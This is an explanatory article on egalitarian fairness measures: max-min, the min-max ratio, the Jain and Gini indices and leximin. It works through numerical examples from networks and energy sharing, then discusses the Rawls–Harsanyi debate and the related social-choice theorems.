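# Min-max and egalitarian fairness measures in shared systems

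## What the measures record and how they are computed

Fairness measures describe how the benefits of a shared resource are divided among the people, households or programs that use it. The resource might be a network link, a computing cluster, a solar roof or a fishery. Engineers and economists use the measures to choose a division before handing anything out, and to score a division that a market or algorithm has already produced.

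Egalitarian measures concern either the participant who gets least or the gaps between participants. The best known is max-min fairness, also called maximin or the egalitarian rule, which means choosing the available division whose smallest benefit is largest. Its users commonly cite the philosopher John Rawls. It competes with the utilitarian measure, which is the total benefit to all participants, and with meritocratic measures, which record how closely benefits follow each participant's contribution. People who apply different standards can reach opposite verdicts on the same division even if they all calculate correctly.

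They can also reach opposite conclusions because one name covers several measures. *Operational Research* (Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues, 2023), an encyclopedic survey of that field, separates two kinds of egalitarian measure. Inequality measures, such as the Gini coefficient and the Jain index, compare participants with one another. Criteria for the disadvantaged, such as maximin, concern how much the worst-off participant has. Much of the applied literature does not distinguish between the two kinds and usually calls both "min-max".

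### Unit, baseline and time window

Every formula starts from a list of numbers u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, one for each of n participants. Whoever defines these numbers has to choose a unit, a baseline and a time window, and each choice can change the result.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, separated choosing which quantity to equalise from measuring how equal it is. They offered a formula only for the measurement.

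Their own network example shows how much a fairness score depends on the quantity measured. Several users send packets of data along one path, and each user has a cap, called a window, on the number of packets still awaiting acknowledgement. In their simplified queueing model, everyone on the path waits equally long for a response, so a fairness index computed on response time is a perfect 1 whatever the windows are. Throughput, the rate at which a user's data gets through, rises in proportion to the window. IBM's network architecture let the largest window be three times the smallest, and with that spread the same index computed on throughput can fall to 0.75. In household energy, changing the unit can reverse the ranking of who benefits most. *Fairness of Energy Distribution Mechanisms in Collective Self-Consumption Schemes* (Couraud, Robu and colleagues, 2025) simulated communities of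 households that share solar power under French rules and tariffs. Small consumers saved more as a percentage of their bills, while large consumers saved more in euros.

The baseline is the outcome that counts as no gain. Couraud and colleagues calculate a household's gain by subtracting its yearly electricity bill inside the sharing scheme from its bill outside the scheme. In *Fairness*, a proposal to an industry forum on network traffic, Jain (1994) uses a more demanding baseline and divides each source's throughput by what that source would get under the max-min rule. In the worked example, three sources share a link that carries 155 megabits per second. Their max-min shares are 100, 40 and 15, but a congestion-control scheme delivers 50, 30 and 75. The resulting ratios are 0.5, 0.75 and 5, and their Jain index is 0.504, where 1 would mean that every source had received the same fraction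 of its max-min share.

When the same index is computed on the raw throughputs, the scheme scores 0.887 and its target, the max-min division, scores only 0.677. The choice of baseline alone makes the scheme appear to improve on a target it clearly missed.

The choice of time window causes a similar problem. Suppose one user gets 10 units today and nothing tomorrow, while another gets the reverse. The division is as unequal as possible on each day but equal over the two days. Jain advises computing fairness at a moment from throughput at that moment, and overall fairness from overall throughput. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), a study of electricity grids after disasters, uses the average fraction of demand served at each connection point over the whole restoration period. If demand is steady, this average is the same for a neighbourhood that has no power for half the period and full power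 for the rest as for one that has half supply throughout. *FairStream* (2024), a benchmark for video streaming, applies its index to an exponential moving average of picture quality, which gives recent moments more weight.

### Three meanings of "min-max"

Max-min fairness, the rule that raises the smallest benefit, is the first thing people may have in mind when they talk about min-max.

Min-max fairness, the counterpart of max-min fairness for burdens such as costs, delays or cutbacks, selects the division whose largest burden is as small as possible. Neerincx and Dobbe list min-max optimisation, alongside proportionality and equality, among the principles that researchers build into algorithms for dividing grid capacity. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, by Radunović and Le Boudec, treats both rules in one mathematical framework. The two rules are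 equivalent whenever each participant's benefit equals a common amount minus that participant's burden. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, uses this equivalence to convert delays and costs into outcomes to maximise, by subtracting each from a large number.

When participants start from different positions, minimizing the largest cut and maximizing the smallest remaining supply can give different results, although some people call both "min-max fair". Suppose two households want 10 and 40 kilowatt-hours and a grid operator has to cut 20 in total. To keep the largest cut as small as possible, the operator takes 10 from each, which leaves them with 0 and 30. To keep the smallest remaining supply as large as possible, the operator takes all 20 from the second household, which leaves them with 10 and 20.

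The min-max ratio is the smallest benefit divided by the largest. It scores a finished division, and equal benefits give a score of 1. Jain, Chiu and Hawe attribute it to Marsan and Gerla, who in 1982 compared users of a local network by their "power", or throughput divided by round-trip delay. Marsan and Gerla called a protocol optimally fair when the ratio of the lowest power to the highest was 1.

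Couraud and colleagues, invoking Rawls, define min-max fairness as maximising the smallest benefit. They assess it with the min-max ratio, which they describe as the typical indicator. But maximising the ratio can select a different division from maximising the smallest benefit, and the ratio can rise while the smallest benefit falls.

### The formulas

The table gives each measure for benefits that are zero or positive and have a positive sum. The symbol Σ means a sum over all participants, and mᵢ is the share that participant i would get if the total were split in proportion to contribution.

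| Measure | Formula | Range | Value that counts as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest benefit | min uᵢ | 0 upward | as high as possible |
| Total benefit | Σuᵢ | 0 upward | as high as possible |
| Min-max ratio | min uᵢ / max uᵢ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Jain index | (Σuᵢ)² / (n × Σuᵢ²) | 1/n to 1 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | average gap between pairs / (2 × mean benefit) | 0 to (n − 1)/n | 0 |
| Meritocratic index | √( Σ(uᵢ − mᵢ)² / n ) | 0 upward | 0 |

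The table omits leximin because it ranks divisions without scoring them. Leximin compares two divisions by their smallest benefits, then by their second-smallest if those are equal, and so on. The division with the larger benefit at the first difference ranks higher. The plain max-min rule compares only the smallest benefits, so it ranks (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 20) equally, although the second leaves one participant far better off and nobody worse off. Leximin ranks (5, 5, 20) higher because its third-smallest benefit is larger. *How to measure efficiency?* (Legrand and Touati, 2007) explains that maximising a single index is sure to avoid this kind of waste when the index rises with every individual gain, which the minimum does not. That is why the networking literature defines max-min fairness recursively. In the simplest networking settings, water-filling finds the leximin division by raising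 all shares together and freezing each one at its limit.

If k of n people receive equal shares and the rest receive nothing, the Jain index is k/n, the fraction of people who received anything. Jain, Chiu and Hawe illustrate this with 20 dollars divided among 100 people. The index is 1 if everyone receives 20 cents, and 0.10 if ten people receive two dollars each and the other ninety receive nothing. The index can also be computed as 1/(1 + V²), where V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

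The k/n result implies that the lowest possible value is 1/n, which occurs when one participant takes everything. De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, list the range as 0 to 1, as many summaries do. The difference is trivial with a thousand participants, but with three the minimum is about 0.33, so a score of 0.37 may look middling when it is close to the worst possible.

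The Gini coefficient is the average gap between pairs of participants, divided by twice the mean. De Carvalho and colleagues average over all n² ordered pairs, including each participant paired with itself, and the table follows this convention, which keeps the coefficient below 1. *Fairly Extreme* (2023), a study of power outages, replaces n with n − 1 in the divisor, so the coefficient is exactly 1 when one participant gets everything. For three participants the second version is 1.5 times the first, so comparing published figures for small groups requires knowing which version each uses. Readers can also mistake the direction, since a high Gini coefficient means inequality and a high Jain index means equality. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) therefore uses the complement of the Gini coefficient, which rises with equality as the Jain index does.

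Researchers sometimes apply the two indices to different quantities. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026), on solar panels connected to a local grid, computes the Jain index on a benefit, the fraction of each owner's output that the grid accepts, and the Gini coefficient on a burden, the energy that the grid refuses. Suppose two owners have 10 and 40 kilowatt-hours to offer. If the grid refuses 2 and 8, each owner sells 80 per cent, so the Jain index is a perfect 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0.3. If it refuses 5 from each, the Gini coefficient is a perfect 0 and the Jain index falls to 0.93. For these two owners, the indices cannot both be perfect if the grid refuses any energy.

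The meritocratic index, from Couraud and colleagues, measures how far the actual split is from one that rewards participants purely for their contributions. Under that split, participant i would receive mᵢ = (cᵢ / Σcⱼ) × Σuⱼ, where cᵢ is the participant's contribution. The index is the root-mean-square gap between the two splits, meaning the square root of the average squared gap across participants. The contributions must be measured separately, which is a hard problem in itself.

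### Four allocations

Suppose three participants share a resource that can be divided in four ways. Allocation A gives them (4, 4, 4), B gives (5, 5, 20), C gives (3, 12, 12) and D gives (1, 1, 40). The participants' contributions are in the ratio 1:1:4.

Allocation B, (5, 5, 20), illustrates the arithmetic. The benefits sum to 30 and their squares sum to 25 + 25 + 400 = 450, so the Jain index is 900/(3 × 450) = 0.667. Of the nine ordered pairs, four have a gap of 15 and the others have none. The average gap is therefore 60/9, or 6.67, and dividing it by 20, twice the mean benefit, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.333. Splitting 30 in the ratio 1:1:4 reproduces B, so the meritocratic index is 0.

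| Measure | A (4, 4, 4) | B (5, 5, 20) | C (3, 12, 12) | D (1, 1, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest benefit | 4 | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| Place in leximin order | 2nd | **1st** | 3rd | 4th |
| Total benefit | 12 | 30 | 27 | **42** |
| Min-max ratio | **1** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Jain index | **1** | 0.667 | 0.818 | 0.367 |
| Gini coefficient | **0** | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.619 |
| Meritocratic index | 2.83 | **0** | 5.61 | 8.49 |

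The max-min rule selects B. All three equality measures select A, and total benefit selects D. Choosing B instead of D lowers total benefit from 42 units to 30, a 29 per cent loss called the price of fairness. Proportional fairness, a compromise that maximises the sum of the logarithms of benefits, also selects B here.

Every participant has more in B than in A; the two who get least go from 4 to 5, and the third goes from 4 to 20. A is therefore not Pareto efficient, since moving to B would help some people (here, all of them) and hurt nobody. Yet the min-max ratio falls from 1 to 0.25 and the Jain index from 1 to 0.667, so choosing between the divisions by either measure would leave all three participants with less. There might be a reason to choose A anyway if a gap of 15 between neighbours does harm of its own, but it would be hard to justify that choice as help for the worst-off.

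Legrand and Touati attribute this to the Jain index not being monotone, so it can fall when one participant gains and no one loses. Jain, Chiu and Hawe had already worked out when this happens, using a "fair allocation mark", the sum of the squared benefits divided by the sum of the benefits. A small gain raises the index if the participant who receives it is below the mark and lowers it if they are above. In B the mark is 450/30 = 15. Giving the third participant, who already has 20, one more unit lowers the index from 0.667 to 0.652.

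Legrand and Touati also prove that a policy which always optimises one index will sometimes score worse on another when more allocations become possible. Two of the four allocations show this. If A is the only possible allocation, the max-min rule selects it and the Jain index is 1. If B also becomes possible, the rule selects B instead. Everyone gains, but the Jain index falls, so a report that tracked only that index would show a decline in fairness.

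The min-max ratio depends only on the smallest and largest benefits, so it is the same for allocations B (5/20) and C (3/12). Jain, Chiu and Hawe argued against the ratio for this reason, because they wanted an index that changes with any slight change in an allocation. Their example was (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5), which both score one fifth. Their own index gives a higher score to C, where two of the three participants tie for the largest benefit. Judged by the smallest benefit, B ranks higher, because its worst-off participant has 5, compared with 3 in C.

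The tie between B and C depends on the baseline. Suppose that each participant already had 10 units before the sharing began and that an analyst counts final holdings instead of gains. B becomes (15, 15, 30) with a ratio of 0.5, and C becomes (13, 22, 22) with a ratio of 0.59, although no one's gain has changed. Jain, Chiu and Hawe prove that their index also rises whenever every member of an unequal group receives the same addition. Here it rises from 0.667 to 0.889 for B and from 0.818 to 0.953 for C. The smallest benefit rises by 10 in every allocation, so the ranking by smallest benefit stays the same.

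B is both best for the worst-off and perfectly meritocratic because of the particular numbers in this example. If the contributions had been in the ratio 1:4:4, C would have been the meritocratic ideal. The order below B is also somewhat doubtful, because the meritocratic index is in the same unit as the benefits and so tends to grow with the amount there is to share. Dividing the index by the mean benefit gives 0.71 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.61 for D. D is then closer to merit than A, the reverse of their order in the table.

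Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed another way to allow for unequal claims, which is to divide each benefit by the participant's "right" to the resource and apply the index to the results. In their example, one consumer pays twice as much as another, and the index reaches 1 when that consumer gets twice as much. With contributions as the rights, B scores 1, A scores 0.82, C scores 0.67 and D scores 0.47. This measure also has no unit, and it puts A well above D. Both scale-free measures use the same standard of perfect reward for contribution, but they rank departures from it differently.

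### Why a high ratio does not show that the worst-off do well

The smallest benefit equals the min-max ratio multiplied by the largest benefit, so a high ratio guarantees a decent minimum only if the maximum is also decent. Allocation A's ratio is four times B's, but its minimum is lower. If A shrank to (0.04, 0.04, 0.04), its ratio would still be 1.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe required a fairness index to be independent of scale, so that it gives the same result in dollars and cents. The min-max ratio meets this requirement, but it therefore also stays the same when everyone becomes a hundred times poorer. Scale independence is useful for comparing how evenly two networks of different capacity divide their resources, but it makes the ratio unsuitable for judging whether anyone is doing well.

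Ogryczak gives an extreme example in which one plan yields (0, 0) for two participants and another yields (2, 8). Any measure of spread is zero for the first plan and positive for the second, so a planner who minimises spread would give both participants nothing. Considering average benefit alongside spread does not help much. The plan (0, 0) has the lower spread and (2, 8) has the higher average, so neither beats the other on both measures and the absurd plan is not ruled out.

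Ogryczak corrects this by subtracting the measure of spread from the mean. The smallest benefit already has this form, since it equals the mean minus the largest shortfall below the mean, which is 4 − 0 for A, 10 − 5 for B, 9 − 6 for C and 14 − 13 for D. The max-min criterion therefore combines the size of the benefits with their distribution, which no pure index of equality does. A milder version subtracts half the average gap between pairs, which is the same as multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient. The results are 4 for A, 6.67 for B, 7 for C and 5.33 for D. This version ranks C first and puts A, the equal division that gives everyone little, last. Ogryczak proves that it never ranks a division above one that is better by both efficiency and fair transfer from richer to poorer.

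The ratio and the max-min rule agree when a perfectly equal division is also Pareto efficient. Ogryczak shows that such a division is the only solution to the max-min problem. Its min-max ratio is also 1. Such a division exists when participants share a fixed quantity that they can divide as finely as they like, and each gets the same use out of a unit. Shared systems often have no such division, because participants have different limits or because equal division wastes capacity that only some of them could use. In the four allocations, A is the equal division, and B is better for everyone.

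The minimum and the min-to-max ratio can rank allocations differently even when the total is fixed. Both (5, 5, 14) and (4, 10, 10) sum to 24, but the first has the higher minimum, 5 against 4, and the second has the higher ratio, 0.40 against 0.36.

The ratio uses only the smallest and largest allocations, so one unusual participant at either end can determine it. Suppose 99 of 100 users get 4 units each. The ratio is 0.1 whether the last user gets 0.4 units or 40. With 0.4, that user has a tenth of what everyone else gets. With 40, nobody has less than 4 units, and the ratio is low only because one user has more.

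The Jain index also responds unevenly to the two outliers. It is 0.992 with the unlucky outlier and 0.597 with the lucky one, because squaring gives large benefits a heavy weight. One person in serious difficulty in a large group barely changes the index, so anyone relying on it will usually miss that person's neglect, whereas the smallest benefit shows it immediately.

Outliers cause another problem for the max-min rule. Ogryczak describes a planner who assigns clients to service facilities when one client lives far from all of them. That client's service is poor under every plan, so maximising the worst outcome gives that client the best service possible but doesn't determine any of the other decisions. Leximin deals with this by fixing the isolated client's service at its best level and then improving the next-worst outcome. At each step, it still gives absolute priority to the worse-off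 person, even if that person gains little and others lose a lot.

The ratio limits how low the Jain index can fall. Jain, Chiu and Hawe prove that the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)², where K is the largest benefit divided by the smallest. For B and C, K is 4, so the minimum is 0.64, slightly below B's score of 0.667. The index reaches its minimum when a fraction K/(K + 1) of participants receive the smallest benefit and the rest receive the largest, as when five participants receive (1, 1, 1, 1, 4). A system that caps the ratio therefore guarantees a minimum Jain index, which is the practical use its inventors had in mind for network windows. The cap does not guarantee the worst-served user any particular amount.

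### Zero and negative benefits

The min-max ratio is 0 whenever one participant gets nothing while another gets something. Allocations (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10) both score 0, as would a division among a thousand participants with one left out. The smallest benefit is also 0 in both allocations. The Jain index distinguishes them, at 0.667 and 0.333, and so does leximin, at the second comparison. When all benefits are zero, the ratio, the Jain index and the Gini coefficient are undefined because each becomes zero divided by zero. Software still has to return something, and returning 1 for perfect equality would give the highest score to a system that helps no one.

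Negative benefits distort the ratio more. They arise naturally when the benefit is a difference from a baseline, because a participant can lose by joining. For benefits of (−2, 4, 10), the ratio of lowest to highest is −0.2. If the highest benefit rises to 20, the ratio rises to −0.1, so the score improves even though the gap widens. If everyone loses, as in (−4, −2, −1), the ratio is 4, and it doubles to 8 if the worst loss doubles.

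Jain, Chiu and Hawe restrict their index to benefits of zero or more, and *Fairly Extreme* defines both the Jain index and the Gini coefficient only for such values. If negative values are allowed, (−4, −4, −4) gets a perfect Jain score of 1, and (−5, 0, 5) gets 0, which is below the minimum of one third for three non-negative values. The Gini coefficient of (−5, 0, 7) is 4, although it cannot exceed 1 for non-negative values.

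Adding a constant so that every benefit is positive makes the ratio of smallest to largest depend on the constant chosen. For (−2, 4, 10), adding 10 gives a ratio of 0.4, and adding 100 gives 0.89. The smallest benefit can be used without this adjustment. A value of −2 means that somebody is two units worse off than at the baseline, and the max-min rule still ranks higher a division in which that person loses only one unit.

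## Rawls's difference principle and Harsanyi's objection

The most influential argument for raising the smallest benefit before doing anything else comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed the difference principle, under which economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest possible benefit to the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi began from nearly the same thought experiment as Rawls but concluded that a society should maximise average utility, where a person's utility is a number for how well off they are, judged by their own preferences.

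### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the choosers know general facts about psychology, economics and politics. They do not know their own talents, wealth, religion or aims, or the history of their society, so nobody can favour a rule because it suits their own wealth or religion. They compare theories of justice two at a time, and their choice is permanent.

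Rawls held that the parties in the original position would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and then applies the difference principle to the inequalities that remain. The first takes priority, so no gain in income can justify giving up a basic liberty.

Part of the argument uses maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty: pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls never thought this rule sensible in general, but in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he gives three conditions that make it reasonable. First, the choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. Second, the worst outcome of the maximin option is satisfactory, so they care little about what they might gain above it. Third, the other options have worst outcomes they could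 not accept.

Rawls argued that his two principles meet these conditions when the alternative is average utility alone. Under his principles, even the least advantaged would keep their liberties and an adequate income, whereas a society maximising average utility might restrict the religion of a small minority if the majority gained enough. The choosers must also be able to keep their agreement in good faith, and Rawls doubted that people could willingly uphold a principle that had taken away their basic freedoms. In his 2001 restatement, he gives the condition about probabilities only a minor role and relies on the other two.

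The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Rawls that shows why the conditions are needed. One option pays 0 or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. If n is 100, maximin selects 0.01 or 1 over 0 or 100, which is normally absurd, but not if the person needs 0.01 to stay alive. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether this kind of choice fits the psychology of rational people in general or only of somewhat eccentric ones. The doubt is fair where the guaranteed minimum is merely tolerable, since many people would risk a tolerable life for a much better one.

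### What the principle applies to

Rawls meant the difference principle for what he called the basic structure of society: its constitution, its economic system, its property law and the family as an institution. It does not apply to how parents treat their children, or to how small groups and associations divide things among their members.

The difference principle defines the least advantaged as those with the smallest share of primary goods, not those who are least happy. Primary goods are things that citizens need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. In the simplest version, where everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the people with the lowest income and wealth over a complete life.

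Anyone who cites Rawls when dividing a network link or the output of a solar roof therefore uses the rule without its original justification. The conditions for the rule might still hold for a household that could lose its heating in winter, an outcome it cannot accept, but not for a viewer whose video would lose some sharpness.

Rawls also did not want to judge a society by the ratio between its smallest and largest shares. The difference principle sets no limit on that ratio, because a list of who has what does not show whether the better-off earned their shares in ways that helped others. Rawls only hoped that fair competition would keep the ratio within a range that people do not find unjust. Couraud and colleagues invoke Rawls but score divisions by the min-max ratio, which Rawls chose not to use as a test.

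### Equal chances of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted the veil of ignorance and rejected the decision rule. Harsanyi had used a similar device in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published on it. In Harsanyi's version, a person choosing between two societies of n people assumes a probability of 1/n of taking each person's place, and then maximises expected utility. The expected utility of a society is

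(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ,

which is the average utility of its members. For a fixed number of people, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

The two rules rank allocations B (5, 5, 20) and D (1, 1, 40) from the previous section differently. If those numbers are utilities, Harsanyi's chooser expects 10 from B and 14 from D and takes D, while Rawls's rule selects B. But if the numbers are quantities of some good, and utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, Harsanyi's chooser also takes B. Maximising average utility can therefore lead to a fairly even division of goods, but average utility doesn't depend on how evenly utility itself is divided.

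Rawls objected that the choosers have no evidence for equal probabilities, or for any others. Harsanyi replied that they cannot avoid using some. Suppose you can choose between receiving 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and receiving 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet implies that you put the chance of a win at one half or more, and choosing the second implies one half or less. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such a high probability. Equal probabilities give the same initial weight to everyone's interests, so there is a moral as well as a statistical reason to use them.

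Rawls also objected to how Harsanyi measures utility. Harsanyi's scale, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is based on a person's choices among gambles, and Rawls saw no moral significance in a taste for gambling. Harsanyi answered that these choices show how much things matter to people. He argued that someone who pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars must attach at least a thousand times as much importance to the prize as to the price. But the buyer may instead enjoy taking risks, and the purchase alone does not show which explanation is right.

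Harsanyi also had an argument that needs no veil. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, it assumes that individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory, and that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. The moral evaluation must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Maximin conflicts with these assumptions. Suppose two people can have utilities of (4, 4) for certain or toss a coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Each expects 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it, but a planner who applies maximin to the final outcomes refuses because someone will end up with 1. A planner who applies maximin to expected utilities accepts the toss. However, this planner ranks (1, 10) and (10, 1) equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either one, which expected utility theory rules out.

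### Harsanyi's cases

In Harsanyi's first example, one person living in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, and so chooses New York however small the risk. Harsanyi added that anyone who consistently followed maximin could never cross a street. Suppose instead that the person maximises expected utility and rates death at 0, the poor job at 90 and the excellent job at 100. They would then choose Chicago whenever the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent.

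The other examples are about dividing resources:

- Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the second.
- A surplus can pay for advanced teaching for a gifted and passionate mathematician, or for training that would help a person with a severe intellectual disability to learn something like tying shoelaces. Maximin pays for the training.
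- A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many able students of higher education. Maximin pays for the treatment, however many students lose their places.

In the last case, the number of losers and the size of their losses make no difference. Rawls defended priority for the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never only as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they do not own is not using them as a means. If it were, he argued, overriding a student's important need to meet someone else's trivial one would be a worse offence.

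Rawls's theory and utilitarianism both have trouble with how much to save for future generations. Technological progress will probably make later generations richer, so under the difference principle the present generation should save nothing for them. Rawls avoided this result with a separate principle of just savings, which Harsanyi called ad hoc. Utilitarian calculations could recommend too much saving. Frank Ramsey's 1928 model could imply saving well over half of national income, and Harsanyi had to argue that Ramsey overstated how much extra utility later generations would get from higher incomes.

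### Rawls's answers

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago is an objection only to the rule for choices, and Rawls later agreed with Harsanyi that using that rule everywhere would be irrational. Rawls replied to the example of the doctor and the patients that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle".

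Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". The antibiotic case becomes a large one if a health service must decide whether to prioritise several hundred thousand patients by how much they would benefit or by how ill they are. Harsanyi asked at what number of people the basic principles of morality would change. His reply is good if the two kinds of case differ only in size.

Rawls's definition of the least advantaged gave him a better answer. He identifies them by income and wealth, and he assumes citizens who can take a normal part in social cooperation. A terminal illness does not place anyone in the group, so the antibiotic case does not test the principle as Rawls stated it. However, the difference principle then gives no guidance about the antibiotic. People who apply maximin directly to health, or to any benefit that some participants can barely use, still face Harsanyi's objection.

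A version of the objection also arises for income. Suppose one economic system gives the poorer group 40 and the richer group 60, while another gives them 39 and 200. Rawls answered that such choices are very unlikely in a society with fair opportunities, and that the government could tax part of the 200 and pass it to the poorer group. A transfer of 2 would change the second system's incomes to 41 and 198, and the difference principle would then select it. A shared system without side payments cannot make such a transfer, so it may have to choose between 40 and 39 for the poorer group.

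Rawls also denied that the choosers are unusually afraid of risk. They are trustees for people whose religious and moral convictions are not negotiable, and they protect those convictions much as a prudent person buys insurance. He accepted that one could express his theory as maximising a utility function, provided that the function reflected citizens' fundamental interests and not their actual preferences. He and Harsanyi disagreed more deeply about whether some interests may be traded for others. Harsanyi thought that a poor country might justifiably curtail some civil liberties to start economic growth. Rawls did not allow that exchange under reasonably favourable conditions. Experiments can show what people choose behind a veil, but not which view is right.

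### The argument from reciprocity

The argument from intolerable outcomes is a much stronger case for protecting liberties than for the difference principle. Rawls conceded this in 2001 and called the failure to explain it a serious fault in the original book. He considered the strongest rival to the difference principle to be "restricted utility", which guarantees the same liberties and opportunities, sets a minimum income and then maximises the average. Nobody under this arrangement faces an unacceptable outcome, so the maximin rule for choices no longer applies.

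Rawls argued against this rival from reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. Suppose two groups of equal size could have (20, 20), (40, 60) or (35, 90). Both groups gain by moving from equality at (20, 20) to (40, 60). Rawls would stop there, because moving on to (35, 90) would raise the average from 50 to 62.5 but take 5 from the poorer group.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this depends on the order of the comparisons. Both groups also gain by going straight from (20, 20) to (35, 90). From there, moving to (40, 60) takes 30 from the richer group. There is a case for starting the comparison from equality, but Rawls has no good reason to consider (40, 60) next. The points on his curve represent different tax rates, and a society need not try them in order. Otsuka's objection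 succeeds against an argument that uses mutual gain alone. Rawls needs the further claim that a loss to the poorer group counts for more than a loss to the richer one, which is close to what he set out to prove.

Otsuka also defends the difference principle by considering whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Rawls discusses, shows why that matters. Three possible constitutions for colonial India give Indians and British people (100, 100), (120, 110) and (115, 140). The difference principle selects the third because its smallest share, 115, is higher than the smallest share under either of the others. Yet the Indians, who are worst off under the third, would have had 120 under the second. Rawls replied that the principle applies to whoever is worst off under each arrangement, not to any named group,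 and that a society which could produce both outcomes could probably find a more equal one. This reply may not fully answer the Indians' complaint.

### Leximin and Hammond's equity axiom

The economist Amartya Sen introduced the leximin rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) to break the ties that plain maximin leaves. Rawls accepted it for cases that need a more specific principle. It does not help Harsanyi's students, because their welfare counts only when the worst-off person is equally well off either way.

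The economist Peter Hammond isolated the moral assumption behind leximin in 1976. Suppose two people prefer different divisions, the same person is the worse off of the two under both, and nobody else is affected. Hammond's equity axiom favours the division that is better for the worse-off person. For example, it favours (2, 3) over (1, 10), although the first person gains 1, the second loses 7, and the total falls from 11 to 5. It would also favour (1.001, 1.002) over (1, 1,000,000), because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

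The axiom mentions only two people, but repeated use extends it to many. Start from (1, 100, 100):

1. Raise the first person to 1.1 and lower the second to 2, which gives (1.1, 2, 100). The axiom favours the change.
2. Raise the first person to 1.2 and lower the third to 2, which gives (1.2, 2, 2). The axiom favours this change too.

A consistent ranking must therefore place (1.2, 2, 2) above (1, 100, 100), even though moving from the second to the first gives one person 0.2 and takes 98 from each of two others. With a thousand others, one could divide the same 0.2 into a thousand steps and take 98 from a different person at each step. Harsanyi's case of the expensive treatment has this form. Hammond showed that anyone who accepts the axiom, ignores who is who and always approves a gain that leaves nobody worse off must rank divisions by leximin. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about the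 thousand must therefore give up one of those assumptions, and the axiom is the obvious candidate.

### Which comparisons between people each rule needs

Leximin and the total also depend on different information. Leximin requires comparisons of levels, such as "Ann is worse off than Ben", while the total requires comparisons of gains and losses, such as "Ann would gain more than Ben would lose".

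Suppose that only the order of the levels in the divisions (2, 3) and (1, 10) means anything. Any relabelling that keeps the order is then equally good, so an analyst may replace 1, 2, 3 and 10 with 0, 10, 11 and 12. The divisions become (10, 11) and (0, 12). The first still has the larger minimum, but it now also has the larger total, 21 against 12, where before it had the smaller one, 5 against 11. The ranking by total therefore depends on the choice of labels.

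Now suppose that only gains are meaningful, so each person's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to the first person's numbers gives (7, 3) and (6, 10). The second total is still larger by 6, but the second division now also has the larger minimum, so it now ranks higher under maximin. An analyst who subtracts a separate baseline for each participant also shifts the zero points, which can change a ranking by smallest benefit but never a ranking by total.

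Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Robert Deschamps and Gevers (1978) turned these observations into theorems. They considered rules that rank divisions by utilities alone, treat people alike regardless of their names, and approve any change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. For the results about levels, they also required that people unaffected by a choice not influence it, and added a mild condition in favour of equality, which excludes leximin's mirror image, the rule that puts the best-off person first.

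| What can be compared between people | Changes that must not alter the ranking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | Any relabelling that keeps the order, the same for everyone | Leximin |
| Gains only | Adding a different constant for each person, or multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive factor | Total |
| Levels and gains | Adding the same constant for everyone, or multiplying by the same positive factor | Leximin or total |

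The last row gives the 1978 result, which requires at least three people and ranks outcomes by their totals whenever those totals differ. Surprisingly, information about both levels and gains does not allow a compromise under these conditions.

These theorems show what a person must be able to measure before using either rule, but not that either rule is morally correct. Harsanyi was willing to use maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation because it needs less detailed comparisons of utility. If a study using maximin put the best top rate at 50 per cent, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was no higher and probably a little lower.

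### Equality, priority and thresholds

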